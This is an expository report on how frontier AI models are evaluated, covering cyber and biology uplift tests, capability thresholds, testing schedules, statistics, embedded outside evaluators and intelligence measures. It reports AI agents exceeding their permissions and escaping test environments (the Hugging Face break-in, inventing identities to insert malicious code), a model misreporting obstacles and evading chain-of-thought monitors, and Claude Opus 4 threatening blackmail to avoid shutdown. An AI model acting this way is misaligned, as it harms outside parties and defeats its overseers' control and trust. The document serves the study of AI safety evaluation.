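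AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the result may understate what it could do with more.

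AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. These samples are so small that if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, so some of the improvement is probably real.

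The simulated network had no defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. This finding is enough to justify restricting who can use the model for hacking, but it does not show that a bank with a competent security team is in danger. AISI is now building simulated networks with active defences to learn more about how the model would perform against better-defended targets.

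Neither question sets nor agent tasks measure what a person can do with a model's help, which is the main concern about biological weapons. Researchers need a controlled trial to measure that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest one published so far, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

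Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have expected AI to help much more. Hong and colleagues suggest it didn't partly because novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and because the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

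But the trial does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the result is compatible with anything from a fourfold drop in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, just short of statistical significance) and at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After the fact, the team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

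The worked example illustrates how little such a null result can settle. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a test with that detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate found nothing, the developer's probability would fall from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. The trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and a null result at that detection rate would lower the probability to about 6.6 per cent. Neither probability is low enough to remove the safeguards in the example. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

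Real incidents are the strongest evidence that a behaviour can happen outside a test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* (2026), which summarises a Live Science report, AISI found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real, unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity trials. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it. AISI noted that some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set up, and that some agents responded by looking for a way round them. The 8 per cent rate therefore applies to agents struggling with hacking tasks, and would probably be lower in ordinary office work. But even one case shows that an agent with internet access may take such actions.

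Incidents can change a company's general view of its models too. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But by the time a company learns from an incident, the harm may already have happened. Reports can also come late. In June an OpenAI agent researching health spending got into Australian government systems, and according to UA.News the authorities complained that they heard about it almost three months later.

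Developers can partly make up for this by turning incidents into tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added bait in the surrounding security systems, to see whether a model would attack those systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But even if a model makes no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. A model that recognises the bait may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

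### Thresholds, and what they did to Astra

A capability threshold is a rule for acting on such evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels for each type of risk. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The extra requirement makes sense for abilities that could let a model escape or attack something during training.

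In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the level on 1 September. *Path to Astra* shows how quickly ordinary benchmarks stop being useful. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously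 unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI described Astra's abilities in the terms of the first condition, which requires success against "many" systems, so deciding from these few examples that Astra had reached the threshold was partly a matter of judgement.

OpenAI had begun to act before it was sure. It paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It also held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the threshold and the recent Hugging Face break-in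 as reasons, so one cannot credit the threshold alone. Acting on "cannot rule out" still fits the worked example, in which a developer should add safeguards at a probability of 5 per cent if the possible harm is 20 times their cost.

The restrictions cover most of the rows in the table. OpenAI limited features by letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, with approved defenders to follow. It limited autonomy with software that monitors the model's chain of thought and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised. To protect the weights, it encrypted the checkpoints and isolated its internal systems more strictly. OpenAI expects the monitoring to interrupt some of users' legitimate work.

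The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed for a different reason. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, or at telling users what it had done. These are faults of behaviour, and the stated reason did not mention any new level of ability. Capability thresholds alone would not have caught them.

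OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It had also resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access. The new model's system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its chain of thought. Honest reporting was one of the areas where OpenAI had found GPT-6.1 lacking. The new model may well be better in this respect, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how good a model has to be before OpenAI will release it.

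### Measuring AI that does AI research

Developers also set thresholds for a model's ability to speed up AI research. Even if such a model isn't dangerous itself, it could shorten the time before more dangerous models appear, and it might corrupt the experiments that later safety decisions depend on. In July 2026, OpenAI rated all its GPT-5.6 models below its High level for "AI self-improvement". GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released above that level, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it.

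The evidence came from five tests listed by thezvi. In one, the model gets the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and must find out what went wrong. In another, it writes a small program that must run faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip. In the others, it must cut the training time of a small language model, improve a trained model within a fixed budget, or enter machine-learning competitions. Thezvi thinks five tests are too few for a full picture but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model for its own research. All five give the model a clear target and a way to check the answer, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth trying.

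In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Yet in the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published the same month as the post, Anthropic found that the model was still well below the level of its human researchers and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends.

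The two findings are compatible, because the share of work that AI does can rise steeply while the pace of research stays well short of double. If Claude's 26 per cent of the work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace in this way. This estimate is rough, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead, and people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads.

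In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Thezvi, who reports the figure, argues that Anthropic could not then be confident that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold for AI research. The estimate applies to a later, unreleased model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. The rule OpenAI used for Astra in August was to act as soon as it could not rule out a level. If Anthropic followed that rule, an estimate that ranges up to 3 would be hard to dismiss.

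### Do thresholds bend under competition?

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI began rewriting its own framework in August, as Astra was approaching the highest level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Critics can reasonably object that a threshold is of little use if the company revises it when a model gets close. But a rewrite can also make rules stricter, and OpenAI presented its changes as improvements to safety.

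The worked example shows how competition could raise the threshold for adding safeguards even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model, and the delay raises the cost of safeguards from 1 to 3. Safeguards are then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 3/20, or 15 per cent. The 70 per cent test was useless before, but a pass would now lead the developer to skip safeguards, even though the model and the evidence are the same, because the 7.3 per cent chance of danger after a pass is below the new threshold. The threshold also rises if three-quarters of the harm falls on other people and the developer counts only her own part. Safeguards are then not worthwhile below 20 per cent, even at the original cost of 1.

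Developers reply that stopping alone may not prevent the harm. If a company's rivals carry on with fewer precautions, the dangerous model still gets built, and the more careful company loses influence over what happens next. This argument has some merit. If half the harm would occur whatever the developer did, her safeguards would remove only 10 of the 20 units, and they would be worth adding only at probabilities above 10 per cent. The argument is stronger against pausing research than against guarding weights or restricting features, since a rival's carelessness does not make it safer for a company to leave its own model unprotected. It also depends on how rivals would actually behave, and every company can make the same argument about the others.

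OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are some evidence that competition doesn't always stop a company from slowing down. It delayed Astra, paused training and gave up a planned release while it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. But the delays lasted weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two months after OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1. By then, Bloomberg reports, both companies had said that it would make sense to pace development. If they agreed to do so together, neither would fall behind the other by waiting, but each would need some way to check that the other was complying.

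## How should evaluation be organised while a system is trained and used?

A capability threshold protects people only if the developer learns that a model is close to it in time to act. The most thorough tests take weeks and need outside experts, so nobody can run them on every checkpoint. But waiting until training ends would be too late for dangers that arise during it. Developers therefore need rules about when to test and how thoroughly.

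Three documents set out such rules. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common practice among the Forum's members, who develop leading models. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose another way, and the European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026.

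### What starts a test

METR's template sets the most specific triggers for evaluation. A developer runs the full evaluation on any model trained with at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one evaluated, and at least once every six months. Effective compute is computation adjusted for better methods, so a company that doubles both its computation and the efficiency of its training has quadrupled its effective compute.

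The six-month rule covers improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts and tools. A rule based only on training compute would have missed GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on CyberSecEval 2, which came from a new harness. Six months is a long wait after a change that large, so a developer should also retest whenever a model gets important new tools.

The Frontier Model Forum adds a trigger for fuller testing, based on metrics that are easy to collect. Some developers track "leading indicators" during training, such as benchmark scores or how well the model predicts text, and look for a break from the pattern of earlier models. A sudden rise in a risky area calls for fuller tests straight away. An unexpectedly low score may also call for them, since it can mean that the test is faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. Baidu's missing end-of-text marker, a training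 fault, first appeared as such a drop.

Developers should also run a new test after an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, because the incident shows that earlier tests missed something. They need to find out whether the behaviour is common or was a rare result of one set-up.

How early to test depends on the danger. According to the Forum's report, amateurs can usually misuse a model only after wide release, so tests for that risk can wait until shortly before it. Tests for autonomous action, deception and abilities that would attract skilled thieves have to come earlier, because these dangers can cause harm while the model is still inside the company.

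The EU Code is less strict about timing than METR's template. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at appropriate trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market, and monitor it afterwards. Developers therefore have considerable discretion over when to run the lighter evaluations. The Code is stricter about acceptable results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers choose how much risk they will accept but must define measurable risk tiers in advance, so they cannot quietly relax the tiers just before a release.

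METR's triggers are numbers, so an outsider could check more easily whether a company had followed them than with the other two documents. But METR's document is only a template, and the Forum's report mostly describes what developers "may" do. Only the Code is backed by law. A sensible programme would combine METR's numbers with the Forum's continuous indicators and fix both in advance, as the Code does for risk tiers.

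### From cheap checks to expert studies

METR's template begins with ordinary benchmarks. A model stays in the lightest tier of testing only if it scores below a set limit on all of them and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Human experts score 79 per cent on one suggested benchmark, ProtocolQA, which tests knowledge of laboratory procedures. METR advises setting the limit well below that because such tests are only a rough guide to danger. The template leaves the limits blank, so a company could set them too high.

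The Frontier Model Forum describes three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators try to find out | Time needed | What leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative assessment | Whether the model is more capable than one already judged safe | Days | Its scores are higher, or too close to call |
| Bottleneck assessment | Whether it can supply a skill whose absence holds attackers back | From a few days to a couple of weeks | No clear bottleneck remains |
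| Threat simulation | How far it helps a person or an agent through a realistic series of steps | Much longer; the biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory | Managers decide on safeguards and release |

The cheap first-tier tests should tolerate many false alarms, because an alarm only leads to another test, while a miss can mean that nobody looks again. If these tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and the expensive tests catch 90 per cent of those passed on, the programme catches 72 per cent. Improving the expensive tests cannot raise this above 80 per cent.

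Each tier has a limitation. A model can match its predecessor on general benchmarks but be better in one narrow, dangerous field. A bottleneck assessment covers one model, but an attacker could combine two models with different strengths. Threat simulations are the most realistic but too expensive to repeat for every model, so the Forum suggests running them occasionally and applying the results to similar models. This is reasonable while models change slowly, but much stronger models were available by the time Hong and colleagues published their results.

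METR's template also limits what a company may do while it waits for results. Before a larger training run, the company writes a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the run will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An internal committee and an outside organisation must both approve it. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops further development until it can. The Forum's report is more permissive and allows limited releases to trusted users while testing continues, if early results suggest little risk.

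### How large a margin to leave

Even a perfect test is only a snapshot, and the model may keep improving until the next one. A developer therefore needs a safety margin between the level that raises an alert and the level that would be dangerous. The margin depends on the time between tests, *g*, the time needed to put safeguards in place, *s*, and the time in which the ability doubles, *d*:

alert level = danger level / 2^((*g* + *s*)/*d*)

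Suppose a developer measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon doubles every 4 months, tests are 6 months apart, and safeguards take 2 months to install. In January a model scores just under the alert level, so the developer does nothing. The July test triggers the alert, and the safeguards are ready in September. By then the horizon has doubled twice since January and is four times as long. If the developer considers 8-hour tasks dangerous, the alert has to be set at 2 hours.

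Monthly tests would reduce the total wait to 3 months, so the alert could be set at about 4 hours 45 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 3 months and the tests stayed 6 months apart, the alert would have to be set at about 1 hour 15 minutes. Stopping training as soon as the alert goes off removes most of the growth during installation, which allows an alert at about 2 hours 50 minutes. But if the test measures only half of the model's real horizon because testers failed to bring out its best performance, each of these alert levels has to be halved.

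A wide margin can burden users with safeguards before they are needed. In the example, if a test fell on the day the model reached 2 hours, the safeguards would be ready six months before the model became dangerous. Frequent cheap tests are the best way to narrow the margin safely. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it does not protect against an ability that appears suddenly.

### How many attempts are enough

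A model that fails a dangerous task in all 30 attempts may still have a true success rate well above zero. If its success rate is *p*, it fails 30 independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 9.5 per cent. Lowering this limit to 1 per cent takes 299 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the limit.

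The limit applies only to the task, prompt and harness she used.

When a model succeeds some of the time, the usual error bar is about two standard errors on either side of the score, where

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so its score on a very large set of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

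Running the same tasks again removes only part of the error in a score, because the evaluator may have happened to pick an easy or a hard set of tasks. Suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of success on half of the 100 tasks and a 30 per cent chance on the others. Running every task five times lowers the standard error from 4.9 to about 3.5 percentage points, but no number of repeats will lower it below 3. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would lower it to 2.2. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two checkpoints on the same tasks, because most of the error from the choice of tasks then cancels out.

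These error bars matter most when the estimate is near an alert level. If the estimated time horizon is 1.5 hours but the error bar extends to 2.5 hours, the developer has not ruled out that the model has reached the 2-hour alert level and should act as if it has.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

An error bar does not account for the evaluator's own choices of data and method. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that METR estimated a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, based on how much faster the company's models have improved since October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A company that had promised to act at a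 factor of 1.5 could therefore find a respectable analysis that put it above or below that threshold.

The remedy is preregistration, in which evaluators write down their questions, scoring rules and statistical methods before they see any results. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers do this to avoid searching for a convenient answer. It also warns that evaluators often discover flaws in a new test only while running it, so a fixed plan may sometimes be undesirable. If they need to change the plan, evaluators can still publish the original, explain what they changed and report the results under both versions.

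Tests of a model's behaviour also need a comparison. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI criticised many tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Scheming is the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers don't share. In one well-known example, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him, but the researchers had deliberately closed off its other options one by one.

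Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended this as a way to show people what the risks look like. It shows what the model can do in such a situation, but not how often it would do so in normal use. A control could give the model the same emails without the planned shutdown, to test whether the threat affected its behaviour.

### When the test itself does harm

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. The test environment then has to prevent what the safeguards normally would, and in 2026 test environments repeatedly failed to do so. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one evaluation. Anthropic's models escaped supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and entered the real systems of outside organisations, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts. OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that two outside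 testing partners had also found model activity beyond the intended boundaries. It blamed the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities.

Evaluators therefore need to test the isolation of a test environment before putting a powerful model in it. Human experts can try to break out first, and the environment should hold no real passwords or accounts. Someone also has to watch the run and be able to stop it. Under strict isolation, a model may do worse than it would in real use because it has no internet access. This loss of realism is usually worth accepting for a model that might attack real systems. Evaluators can partly make up for the missing access with simulated websites and networks, like those AISI builds.

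### Who should test, and what should they see?

Most leading developers have separate teams for testing and building models, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum also describes giving the final decision to someone outside the testing team, so that the testers feel less pressure from the project's schedule. The testers, the builders and the person who decides all still work for a company that wants to release the model.

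Outsiders can find weaknesses that insiders miss or have little reason to look for. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that the part of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

Access and time limit what outsiders can find. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with access to the finished model, a "railfree" variant (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents,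 whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, argues that outsiders should examine the whole training run, because an earlier checkpoint might still write openly in its chain of thought about aims that the finished model might have learned to hide. It proposes three levels of access.

At the first, outsiders test intermediate checkpoints, or send their tests to the developer to run. At the second, they inspect the training data and the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning. This inspection could show whether training had rewarded deceptive behaviour, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or incentives spread across hundreds of tasks.

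At the third depth, outsiders read the record of training decisions. Suppose a developer sees alarming reasoning in the chain of thought and adds training examples with nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after twenty rounds the developer may have unintentionally trained the model to write reasoning that looks harmless. A reviewer who saw only the final data could easily miss this. The record is also less of a trade secret than the data, so it may be easier to share.

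Apollo intends to sell or provide this kind of assessment, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its case rests on the prediction that scheming would be detectable during training but much harder to detect afterwards, and the post's author puts the chance of this at somewhat above 50 per cent. Still, the first step requires little effort, and it need not delay a release because outsiders can test checkpoints while training continues.

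### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites sources who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

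Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. On 15 October it announced a more independent evaluator, METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models.

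METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels. Evaluators at the middle level have less access but may publish without approval, while those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, give their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

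| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Most internal tools, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of interventions | A handful of models and selected tests |
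| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed | The same, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can speak freely only to approved staff and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027.

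Another important gap in the pilots is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Even when evaluators have generous access, the public can be left with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but says the details could have helped others speed up too. He also says the project was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before them.

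His reason is plausible, and it also suits the company. METR's right to say how much material Anthropic had removed, and whether its findings depended on that material, is therefore valuable, because it lets readers know what they are taking METR's word for. Both companies can also choose their evaluators and end the arrangement, even if they promise editorial freedom.

### Monitoring after release

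Companies let their own staff and agents use a model before they release it. Outsiders have begun to examine this stage too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risk from agents working inside the companies.

Release exposes a model to far more situations than testing does. Suppose it does something harmful once in 1,000 sessions. An evaluator who runs 299 tests has a 74 per cent chance of missing it, but a million sessions with users would contain about 1,000 cases. Users also connect models to new tools and find new ways round the safeguards. The EU Code therefore asks developers to keep checking whether their safeguards still work, and to track and report serious incidents.

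Finding the cases is difficult because most flagged sessions may be harmless. If automatic monitoring catches 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it will flag about 10,900 sessions out of the million, of which only 900 are harmful. Someone has to read the flagged sessions, or a second, more expensive check has to sort them, much like the tiers used before release. The developer also needs a rule for responding to confirmed cases. For example, the rule might require new tests within days and suspend the feature involved until the results are in.

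Monitoring is most useful when harm builds up gradually and the developer can reverse the release. The Frontier Model Forum notes that monitoring helps much less with sudden, severe harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a feature within hours, but it can't monitor or withdraw a stolen copy.

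## Can a system's general ability be put on one scale?

A developer can set an alert level below a danger level only if she has a scale that includes both. For one skill, such as breaking into computers, she can build a scale from tests of it. General ability is harder, because she also has to decide which skills belong to it and how much each should count. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intelligence, which nobody can calculate exactly, and practical scales, which combine test results but make some large simplifications.

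### Two definitions of intelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays out for a correct guess. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

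Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and answers 10 shows this preference, since a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers but gives 58 next.

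Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A generalist that earns 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in them scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.0001, or about 0.275. A specialist that earns 0.1, 0.1 and a perfect 1 scores about 0.038. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

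Nobody can calculate the exact score. Finding *K* requires knowing that no shorter program produces the same environment, but some shorter programs never finish running, and no general method can identify all of them. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives it as the reason the measure is incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent in a random sample of environments, but this would give only an estimate.

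The score also depends on the language the programs are written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be a very simple environment and Deep Blue would rank much higher. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but they had no satisfactory way to choose the right language.

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, rejects the idea of one absolute scale for all possible minds. He also objects to measuring skill alone, because developers can buy skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. For him, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Leaving out the averaging and the weights, each task contributes

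skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour the task finally requires differs from the behaviour that was enough during practice. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while practising.

Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. One needs 0.2 units of experience and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The other needs 0.5 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1. Both would get the same mark on an ordinary benchmark. Chollet's exact quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so they can only be approximated.

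Legg and Hutter's question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult shows how the definitions differ. On their measure, learning quickly raises an agent's score somewhat, because a slow learner misses rewards in the meantime, but knowledge the agent had from the start counts just as much. On Chollet's measure, a system that starts out able to do everything in the test scores poorly. His measure also requires someone to choose a range of tasks and decide how much each is worth. He recommends the range of tasks that humans can learn, because he thinks it is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess.

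Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put this idea into practice. (They are unrelated to the ARC science questions used to compare data recipes.) Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes, so that further knowledge gives no advantage.

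Models have since caught up. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first version as nearly saturated. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles in the second version. On the third version, which consists of interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness.

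These scores show less about intelligence in Chollet's sense than they seem to. A high score means high efficiency only if the system had little relevant practice, but the puzzle format has been public since 2019, and developers can train a model on as many similar puzzles as they like. The score measures the top of Chollet's fraction, but the bottom is unknown. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the tests may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* asks whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems, which the original test does not check.

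A test of learning itself may be closer to the definition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience. The first results suggested that they struggle to do so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes the best-known attempt at a single scale.

### From exam questions to an index

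A score of 70 per cent means little without knowing how hard the test was. Educational researchers deal with this by using item response theory, which places people and questions on the same scale. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

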